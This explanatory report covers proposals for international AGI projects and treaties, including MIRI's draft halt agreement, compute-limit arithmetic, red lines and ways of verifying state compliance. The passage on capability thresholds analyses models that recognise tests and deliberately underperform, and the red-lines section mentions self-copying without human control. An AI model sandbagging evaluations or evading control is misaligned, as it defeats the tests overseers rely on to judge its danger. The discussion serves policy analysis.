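Competition eventually ended the arrangement. In 1984, President Reagan decided that the United States would benefit from rival satellite companies. These companies then complained about the advantages Intelsat gained from its intergovernmental status, according to GAO. In 2000, Congress required Intelsat to privatise, and privatisation began the following year, according to *Communication Breakdown*.

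Intelsat shows that a leading state will sometimes share a valuable technology on terms that reduce its control over time. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway, and cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to promise to renegotiate the terms later.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation, uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders of its proposed project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite Taiwan's chip factories, to improve the chances that China would join later. The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought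 concedes that this is unjust to almost everyone else.

The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, as Intelsat did for its satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Other states and companies could buy the last 23%. Countries in good standing could also buy access to some models and trade in AI products. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

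Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, only with the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks that the model could not automate much of AI research. Members could develop other abilities, such as forecasting, more freely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says it is uncertain whether developers can separate abilities in this way. It also describes most of its contents as work in progress that Forethought does not plan to continue.

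### When the leading state can decide alone

With weighted votes, a state can pass a decision alone if its share reaches the required majority, and can block one alone if the other members' combined share falls short of that majority. The shares below are invented.

| Leading state's share | Majority needed | Can it pass a decision alone? | Can it block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than half | No | No |
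| 30% | Two-thirds | No | No |
| 40% | More than half | No | No |
| 40% | Two-thirds | No | Yes |
| 52% | More than half | Yes | Yes |
| 52% | Two-thirds | No | Yes |
| 70% | Two-thirds | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the leader has 52 votes and its four partners have 18, 12, 10 and 8. Under a two-thirds rule, the leader needs 15 more votes, which it can get from the largest partner or from any two of the others. The partners can block the leader only if the largest and at least two of the smaller ones refuse. They cannot pass anything without the leader, because together they have only 48 votes.

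If companies without voting rights hold the stakes of 12 and 10, only 78 votes remain. The leader's 52 are exactly two-thirds of those, so it can pass anything alone without buying more shares.

Forethought's plan has the same weakness. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have from the start. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds. But companies could buy up to 23% of the equity as non-voting shares. If they bought all of it, and only voting equity counted, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make major decisions alone.

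In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to major decisions, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this rule, and anyone who adapts the treaty should restore it. Intelsat avoided the problem by requiring a fixed percentage of votes in addition to the American votes, however many the United States held.

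### Open Global Investment

Open Global Investment would change the least, because foreign investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. Under the full proposal, any government or citizen could invest in an AGI company, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the company but promise not to seize it or tax it punitively. The proposal's supporters trust ordinary property law more than a new treaty body, and they hope foreign governments with a stake in the company would feel less need to race against it.

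In the two main versions, the host licenses either several companies, which continue to race each other, or only one. A single company could buy its rivals and gain a long lead, but it would also have the dangerous power of a monopoly.

Shares might give outsiders little control. One illustration of the model includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Citizens of poor countries would also have very little say, because the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Supporters reply that these citizens would have even less influence over a project owned by the US government. This is probably right, but it is a low standard for an international project.

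### Why the United States would join

The United States could probably build AGI without partners, so it would need a reason to share control. Forethought suggests that allies could help with the cost, and that some foreign researchers might refuse to work on a purely American project. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. However, the 10% of equity for countries in good standing appears to raise no money. If so, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost for 52% of the profit, which is a poor deal unless its partners contribute something else.

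US allies have leverage through their place in the chip supply chain. They could promise a secure supply or threaten to withhold it. Forethought admits that many such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. In that case, though, the US might decide to share nothing.

Intelsat is only modest evidence on this point. The United States shared its satellites largely to win prestige in the Cold War, and no ally had pressed it to do so. In 2026 the White House opposed new international AI bodies and briefly stopped two companies from sharing models with Britain. This record offers little support for Brundage's hope that President Trump would see a joint project as a historic deal. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside, and nobody has yet answered this objection.

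### Whether a monopoly could entrench a government

A government that controlled the only AGI could use it to watch its opponents, run its army and outmanoeuvre other states. Forethought thinks the first AGI project could in effect become a world government. It argues that a coalition of democracies is safer than a single country, because each member would insist on checks against the others. Brundage similarly wants to separate where AI is built from who decides how people use it, as governments do when they regulate an electricity monopoly.

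Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt and split its model weights so that no one could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. Its rules would forbid AI that is loyal to one country or person. The arrangement would last until 2045, or until five years after AGI if that came sooner.

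These measures would make the project harder to seize before AGI exists, but they are less reliable afterwards. Engineers must decrypt a model to run it, and soldiers who controlled an American data centre could try to copy the model or disconnect the switch. A founder that could use the switches alone could also threaten to shut everything down whenever it lost a vote. Some supporters of Open Global Investment suggest a better version, in which data centres run only while they receive coded messages from a minimum number of countries. But no one has shown how the partners could enforce their rights against a member that already had a decisive advantage.

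### Merging rival companies

Competing AI companies have different software, investors and trade secrets, and competition law may forbid them to combine. Brundage accepts that governments would probably have to grant special permission. He thinks companies might agree because they fear being nationalised or heavily regulated, or because they want the revenue and prestige. His gradual method makes the engineering easier because companies could test one another's models long before sharing a training run.

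Forethought's proposal mostly avoids a merger by contracting out the work. But the project's members would also ban frontier training outside it, so a company that did not win the contract would lose much of its business. Forethought does not say how much compensation that company would receive or who would pay it. Under Open Global Investment, the chosen company could buy its rivals with its own shares, which is a familiar corporate practice but very expensive. The proposals therefore have a reasonable answer to the technical part of the objection but not to the financial part.

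### Arriving at the danger sooner

Pooling chips and ideas could lead to dangerous AI sooner. Brundage expects progress to speed up at the third step of his plan, and Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought says it would "gladly" accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over when to stop.

Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, with rival companies three months apart. A joint project might reach AGI in four years with an 18-month lead. If it used the whole lead for safety work, it would finish six months later than the companies would have, after a much more careful final stage. If it used none of the lead, the world would have one year less to prepare.

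The bargain therefore depends on a real lead and the project's willingness to use it. A theft could quickly erase the lead, and a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars might not want to wait. A project that excluded China might also push Beijing to spend more on its own. MAGIC is less open to this objection because it would not build stronger models until it had proved the existing ones safe. Brundage and Forethought could adopt part of that rule by having the founding agreement specify which test results would force a pause and require a large majority to end it.

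## Writing limits into a treaty

Several plans for a joint AI project depend on a ban on large training runs outside it. States could also agree to a ban, or to milder limits, without building AI together. The drafters of any such agreement must decide what to limit, where to set the limit, who may change it, and how the agreement ends.

### Four things to limit

| Limit on | Example of a rule | Main strength | Main weakness |
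|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Engineers can estimate it before a run begins | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| Capabilities | No model that can attack a power grid unaided | It addresses the danger directly | Tests may miss the ability, and they come after training |
| Uses | No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | It need not slow research | The model stays available to anyone who ignores the rule |
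| Chip stocks | No unregistered group of more than 16 advanced chips | Inspectors can count chips | The same chips also do permitted work |

Many treaty drafts limit training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it imposes duties such as testing and reporting above that threshold. Some treaty drafts would forbid training altogether at 10^24 FLOP.

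Drafters also disagree about which compute to count. Some would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Others would add later training and the compute used to run the model. Some models now give better answers by using more compute on each question, and a limit on pre-training alone would not restrict this.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

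The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Four of its staff have written one of the most detailed treaty texts so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They set out fifteen articles with commentary and describe their numbers as best guesses.

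Article I forbids each party from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the article adds a presumption that any unauthorised development above the agreement's limits aims at superintelligence. An accuser would have to prove the size of a training run but not what its developers intended.

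Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developers use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may continue to train models that existed before the agreement, but only up to 10^23 FLOP. The agreement's technical body can make exceptions, for instance for medical AI and self-driving cars.

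The 10^24 limit is below the amount developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. But those limits lapsed in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

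Article V gives each party 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored facility. The parties must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their chips and may continue running existing models. Articles VI and VII extend monitoring to chip factories and to how the chips are used, and the governing council may cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

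Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across unmonitored computers, or improve AI chips. Parties may not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Under Article IX, a national agency penalises violations, and American and Chinese officials may interview researchers.

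Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for doing so. The Act treats information about making atomic weapons as secret by default, even when private citizens produce it. They add that nobody has settled whether this rule is constitutional. A ban on some AI research would raise the same question for a much more open field, whose main conferences draw about 70,000 people.

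Under Article III, an Executive Council runs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. Both must consent to any decision, so the Council can act quickly, but only when they agree. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Surprise inspections also need the Council's consent, so either power could refuse one on its own territory. The Council can amend the agreement for every party, so India or Britain could acquire new duties without a vote.

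The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once safety researchers have years of proven success and governments can control misuse, but they don't specify the exact conditions. Meeting them might take decades. Amendments need both Council members' approval, so either member could prolong the halt for as long as the other stayed in the agreement.

A state may withdraw under Article XV with 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, it must hand over or disable its registered chips and its chipmaking equipment, and other parties may still act against it if it then tries to build superintelligence. A small state would have little choice about complying, but it is hard to see who could force the United States or China to comply. The commentary mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's data centres.

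### The training limit in chip-days

A limit in FLOP is hard to picture, but anyone can convert it into the number of chips and days that a training run would need. The result depends on how fast the chips are and how much of that speed the run achieves. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use this format and reach half the maximum speed, or 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the limit equals:

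10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 11,691 chip-days

With 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 is half as fast, and the figure doubles to about 23,400. The table uses the faster format.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of old models) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
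| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A data centre with 100,000 chips could break the main limit in an afternoon, so an annual inspection would be nearly useless. Anyone may keep up to sixteen chips unregistered, but breaking the limit with that many would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical for someone trying to cheat.

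But the same 16 chips could exceed the limit on further training in about ten weeks. Someone could download a powerful older model, train it for a dangerous purpose and break the agreement without owning any chips that had to be registered. Scher and colleagues say the chip threshold might have to fall to eight, which would double the time to about 21 weeks.

### How better methods erode a compute limit

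Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues used older estimates with a similar rate, a factor of ten every two years. At the threefold rate, a limit fixed at L would after t years permit models as capable as those that needed L × 3^t at the start. To hold the permitted capability steady, the parties would have to lower the limit to L ÷ 3^t.

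| Years after the start | Starting-year equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

After two years, a fixed compute limit would permit models as capable as those that took nine times as much compute at the start. By then, the 16 unregistered chips could match in 81 days a model that would once have taken them two years to train. After a little over four years, the ban would have to start at 10^22 FLOP to stay equally strict, and those chips can reach that amount in a week.

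Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

This erosion is the main reason for the research ban. Suppose the ban reduces the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times. A fixed limit would then permit 2.25 times as much after two years, instead of 9 times as much, but still almost 58 times as much after ten years. A halt that might last decades therefore needs a falling limit even if most researchers obey the ban.

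Someone must have the power to lower the limit. In MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a permanent reduction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, proposes that all the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Drafters could also have the limit fall by a fixed proportion each year unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged, so that a deadlock would make the treaty stricter rather than weaker.

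### Limiting capabilities instead

A capability threshold applies no matter how little compute a model's training took. A treaty could, for example, forbid any model that can design a pathogen. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test reveals a forbidden ability, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

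Test results can also be wrong. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that succeeds at half or more of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model's true success rate is 60%. On a test of 20 tasks, the model would score below half by chance about 13% of the time. With 100 tasks, this falls to about 2%.

Adding tasks to a test does not help if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. If it fails a quarter of the tasks it could do, its measured success rate falls from 60% to 45%, and it will score below half on a 100-task test about 82% of the time. A longer test makes this wrong result more likely, because it measures the false rate more precisely. The International AI Safety Report found that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

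Drafters can allow for such errors by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. If agents become dangerous when they can complete month-long hacking tasks, a treaty could stop development at tasks of about a week. The length of task that agents can complete would then have to double twice to reach the dangerous level. At the pace the UN panel cited for some software tasks, this would give states 8 to 14 months to catch a model that the tests had missed.

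A treaty can also combine the two kinds of threshold. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a treaty can use it to decide which training runs need permission, then use tests to check whether the compute limit is still low enough. Article XIII of MIRI's draft lets the technical body test models from approved runs and revise the thresholds based on the results. This seems better than using either measure alone, though a model that hides its abilities during tests could still mislead the people who set the limit.

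### Objections to a halt

A halt would give up whatever future models might contribute to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. They accept the remaining loss because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Their reply depends heavily on that figure, which nobody can estimate reliably. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller could reasonably reject a halt of several decades, since many people might die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure.

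Scher and colleagues warn that if governments wait until the danger is clearer, the world may not recognise the right moment to act. If developers have already trained a dangerous model, inspectors must also monitor what people do with it, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues judged that models as of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to need this monitoring. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that judgment needs updating.

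Secret development is a more practical worry, because a state that cheated successfully would have no competitors. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, that large data centres are hard to hide, and that leading companies employ only about 5,000 of the relevant researchers, any of whom might report a violation. This is a good reason to doubt that a large project begun soon could stay secret. The argument weakens as training gets cheaper, and they admit that leaders may one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a covert project and abandoning the agreement.

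The last objection is that governments could abuse their powers to enforce the treaty, which would include tracking chips, questioning scientists and, as a last resort, attacking data centres. Scher and colleagues agree that this could happen but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and transparency.

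Their own draft provides only part of this protection. Article XII allows one party to use cyberattacks or military force, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### A framework first, then protocols

MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for its proposed agreement. It outlines a slower route that starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration and shared information. Next come secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, then negotiated limits and trials of verification, and finally the full agreement. The incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 would fit an early stage.

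Governments took a similar route to protect the ozone layer. In March 1985, the Vienna Convention committed its parties to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limit on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then required industrialised countries to halve, within about a decade, their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

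The protocol was easy to tighten because the parties can lower the limit on a chemical it already covers without ratifying the change. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new limit binds every party. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

An AI convention could follow the same pattern. It would define terms, require states to report large training runs, and establish a secretariat and regular meetings. One protocol could then limit training compute, with a voting rule for lowering the limit, and another could ban certain uses. States that refused the first protocol could still join the second.

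Drafters should leave the compute limit out of the convention. Almost four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force in January 1989. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year over the same length of time, a limit set at the start would end up allowing capabilities that had originally required over sixty times the permitted compute.

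The ozone treaty is an imperfect precedent for AI, because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were on the way. Developers also get more capability from each FLOP of training every year, whereas the damage per tonne of CFCs stayed the same. The 1992 climate convention shows how the method can fail. Countries took five years to agree on its first protocol, which the United States never ratified.

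A full treaty avoids this gap and keeps together rules that depend on one another, such as a compute limit and a research ban. But states must accept all of it at once, including the parts they like least. A framework is the better choice for 2026, as long as governments start work on the first protocol immediately.

The framework that Guterres requested in November is closer to this course than to a full treaty. In the Security Council, he also called for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Washington may not accept even this, because it opposes new international AI bodies.

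### Red lines

States could also ban a few things that almost nobody defends and leave the rest of AI development alone. Campaigners proposed this in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025. On the campaign's page *red lines*, they urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with robust enforcement. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, according to CADE Project's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

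The organisers left the word "extinction" out of their main message because they thought it would stop heads of state from signing. MIRI's draft, by contrast, opens with alarm that everyone could die. Drafters who want many signatures should keep such claims out of the preamble, since a state can support a ban without sharing the reasons behind it.

The call does not specify the red lines, but the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* gives two kinds of possible examples. Some would forbid people to use AI for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance or nuclear warfare. Others would forbid AI systems to do certain things, such as copy themselves without human control, even when someone asks them to.

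Bans on uses are easier to write, but they may add little to existing law. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already bans its parties from developing such weapons by any means. A new agreement would help more if it also required governments to make AI developers test for this danger and prevent it.

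Bans on AI behaviour need as much drafting as compute limits. For a rule against self-copying, drafters would have to specify whether it covers copies that an operator requests, which test counts, and whether one failure in a thousand attempts breaks the rule. Testing could also fail to detect violations by models that behave well only during tests.

Support for red lines has grown, but the deadline is about to pass. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In late November, Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines.

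Some campaigners want governments to agree on red lines before they create an agency. Inspectors need to know what they are looking for, and states may hesitate to fund an agency whose powers they cannot predict. Governments can also write a ban into their own criminal law while still negotiating the agency's budget and voting rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead set out its prohibitions and created its inspectorate in the same text.

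The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty could rely on experienced inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows the risk of a ban without an inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

Whether states should agree on a ban before they can verify it therefore depends on the red line. They can ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons immediately, because even an unverified promise gives their own armed forces a clear rule. A ban on dangerous behaviour by AI models will mean little until someone has the access and the tests to detect a violation, so governments should negotiate the ban and the testing body together.

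## Verifying that states comply

States that accept a limit on training will want to know whether their rivals are complying. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has checked that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. AI inspectors would have to do the same, because a government could accurately report every chip in ten data centres and leave out an eleventh data centre entirely.

Inspectors can test correctness by examining what a state shows them, but testing completeness is usually much harder because they have to look for things nobody has told them about.

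### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA (2013) describes both checks as its right and its obligation under its standard agreements with states. A tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, covers most of the procedure:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the design with the real building, because someone could divert material through an undeclared pipe or room.
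2. The plant keeps accounts. Inspectors add what it received to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with the stock they measure. A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 518 kg, they must decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kg.
3. Cameras and seals watch the material between visits. A broken seal does not prove theft, but it tells inspectors to measure again.
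4. Inspectors take samples for laboratory analysis. They also wipe surfaces, since tiny particles can reveal work that the state did not report.
5. Where a state has accepted the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit places outside the declared plants. The IAEA calls this complementary access.

Accounts, seals and material samples mainly show whether a state's declaration is correct, while surface wipes and visits to other places help show whether it is complete.

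### The same two questions for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to large-scale computing. Declarations are correct if the jobs that a data centre declares, such as training a model, happened as described and obeyed the rules. They are complete if the declared data centres did no other large jobs and there are no undeclared data centres or scattered groups of chips big enough to matter.

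A state that cheats carefully will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the state will build the hidden data centre, and inspectors will catch it about 30% of the time.

In a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle test all four claims, so if one failed, the others would act as backups. They warn that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

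*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to design and put in place. The table combines these estimates with later evidence on what is ready.

| Method | What it can detect | What it could expose | Ready at the end of 2026? | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that are not where their owner says | Who owns chips, and where | Yes, but tracing existing chips would be slow | Under 1 year |
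| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Building layout and security | Yes | Under 1 year, or under 2 for joint monitoring of entrances |
| Power monitoring | Work that does not match the declaration | How busy the chips are, and perhaps what kind of work they do | Meters yes, reliable detection of cheating no | 1–3 years |
| Network monitoring | Undeclared training across many chips | Model data, if devices read the traffic | Speed limits yes, trusted reading devices no | Under 1 year for speed limits, 1–3 for sensors |
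| Records and re-running | False descriptions of jobs | Model weights, data and code, if the checking computers leak | Records yes, re-running no | Under 1 year for records, 1–5 for re-running |
| Hardware features | Forbidden jobs, as the chip runs them | Code and data, if someone breaks the security | No | Mostly 2–5 years |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Any violation that staff know about | Trade and state secrets, if questions stray | Yes | Under 1 year |
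| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Anything that spies find | Yes, for states with strong agencies | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these times. They also assume that governments act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The times are measured from when governments provide that level of support, so the two years since the estimates appeared do not count toward them.

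### Registering chips and inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips there and follow them to the data centres that use them. Owners would update the register whenever they sold or moved a chip. The register would reveal commercially useful information, but much less than the models themselves would.

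Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch also identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Inspectors with legal powers would probably find many more.

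A register that covered 99.5% of those 20.2 million chips would still miss about 100,000. A state that held all the missing chips could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within hours.

At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips and check the identity of a random sample. They could install cameras facing the racks and monitor what goes in and out of the building. During construction, they could compare the site with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Ordinary serial numbers are too easy to fake, so inspectors would eventually want a secure identifier inside each chip.

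Officials from the host government could accompany the inspectors, as they do in nuclear arms control. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to build AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspecting a data centre does not also expose a military site.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing. Inspectors could find out now by reading the code, but this would show them some of the host's most valuable secrets. Governments that will not allow this have to wait for better instruments or switch the chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a shutdown wherever the available checks cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stay off. A shutdown is reliable, but it could disrupt hospitals and businesses that may depend on the same machines.

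### Monitoring power and networks

A chip's power use varies in patterns that depend on the work it is doing. An inspector could therefore watch an operator run a permitted job, record the pattern, and later look for departures from it. The inspector would need to see the code during the recording but not afterwards.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip could reveal hidden training. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was either idle or answering prompts. The detector caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

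That is an impressive result for a single chip running a small model. At the same false-alarm rate, however, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only one alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms on isolated chips because a large training run would involve thousands of chips at once. They would still need to test the method in a full data centre before relying on it.

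The detector also depends on the operator being honest during the recording. When Kimpson left a declared kind of work out of the recording, the detector could raise alarms almost constantly, which an inspector would notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

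Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies in which detectors learned from labelled examples of both training and permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured electrical current and reached 97% accuracy on kinds of model that their detector had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips and reached 98% across nine types of chip, but detection fell as low as 43% against some unfamiliar disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector also did worse against one disguise, but a second test raised its detection rate back to at least 98%. A government would have far more money and time to invent disguises than these researchers.

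Network traffic can also help distinguish large training runs from other uses of chips. A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, while chips that answer users' text questions can work in much smaller groups. To hinder large training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the equipment and watch it with cameras without seeing any code. However, the slow connections might also hamper legitimate image or video services, and they would offer less protection as developers learned to train models over slower networks.

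Devices that read the traffic itself would reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record traffic for later checks. Such devices could also be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the designs and take apart a random sample. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

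### Re-running a sample of the records

Operators could keep a log of every large job, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would then check it as follows:

1. The operator submits a sealed log that nobody can alter later.
2. Inspectors choose entries at random.
3. A computing centre that both sides trust repeats a short part of each job, starting from one saved copy of the model, and compares the result with the next copy.
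4. The centre reports whether the two match but keeps the model and data secret.

This takes much less computing than repeating everything. However, even without cheating, two runs may differ slightly, so the centre has to tolerate small differences, which a forger might exploit. Baker and colleagues list the detection of forged records among the unsolved problems. The centre would also hold copies of some of the world's most valuable models. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side should supply and secure the computers, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the building.

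Suppose an operator has misdeclared 2% of the logged jobs, and re-running a job always exposes a false entry. If inspectors check 100 random entries, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the inspectors have about an 87% chance of finding at least one false entry. If they check 150, that chance rises to about 95%.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance of finding one in 100 checks | Chance of finding one in 150 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
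|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 14% | 2,995 |

If 2% of entries are false and re-running exposes only half of those, each random check has a 1% chance of finding one, and 100 checks will find at least one only 63% of the time. A forbidden training run could be one entry among a million small jobs, so inspectors should weight their random selection by computing time. A run that used 2% of the chip-hours would then have a 2% chance of selection on each draw.

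Random checks of a log can show whether its entries are correct, but inspectors could re-run every entry and still not find a job that the operator left out.

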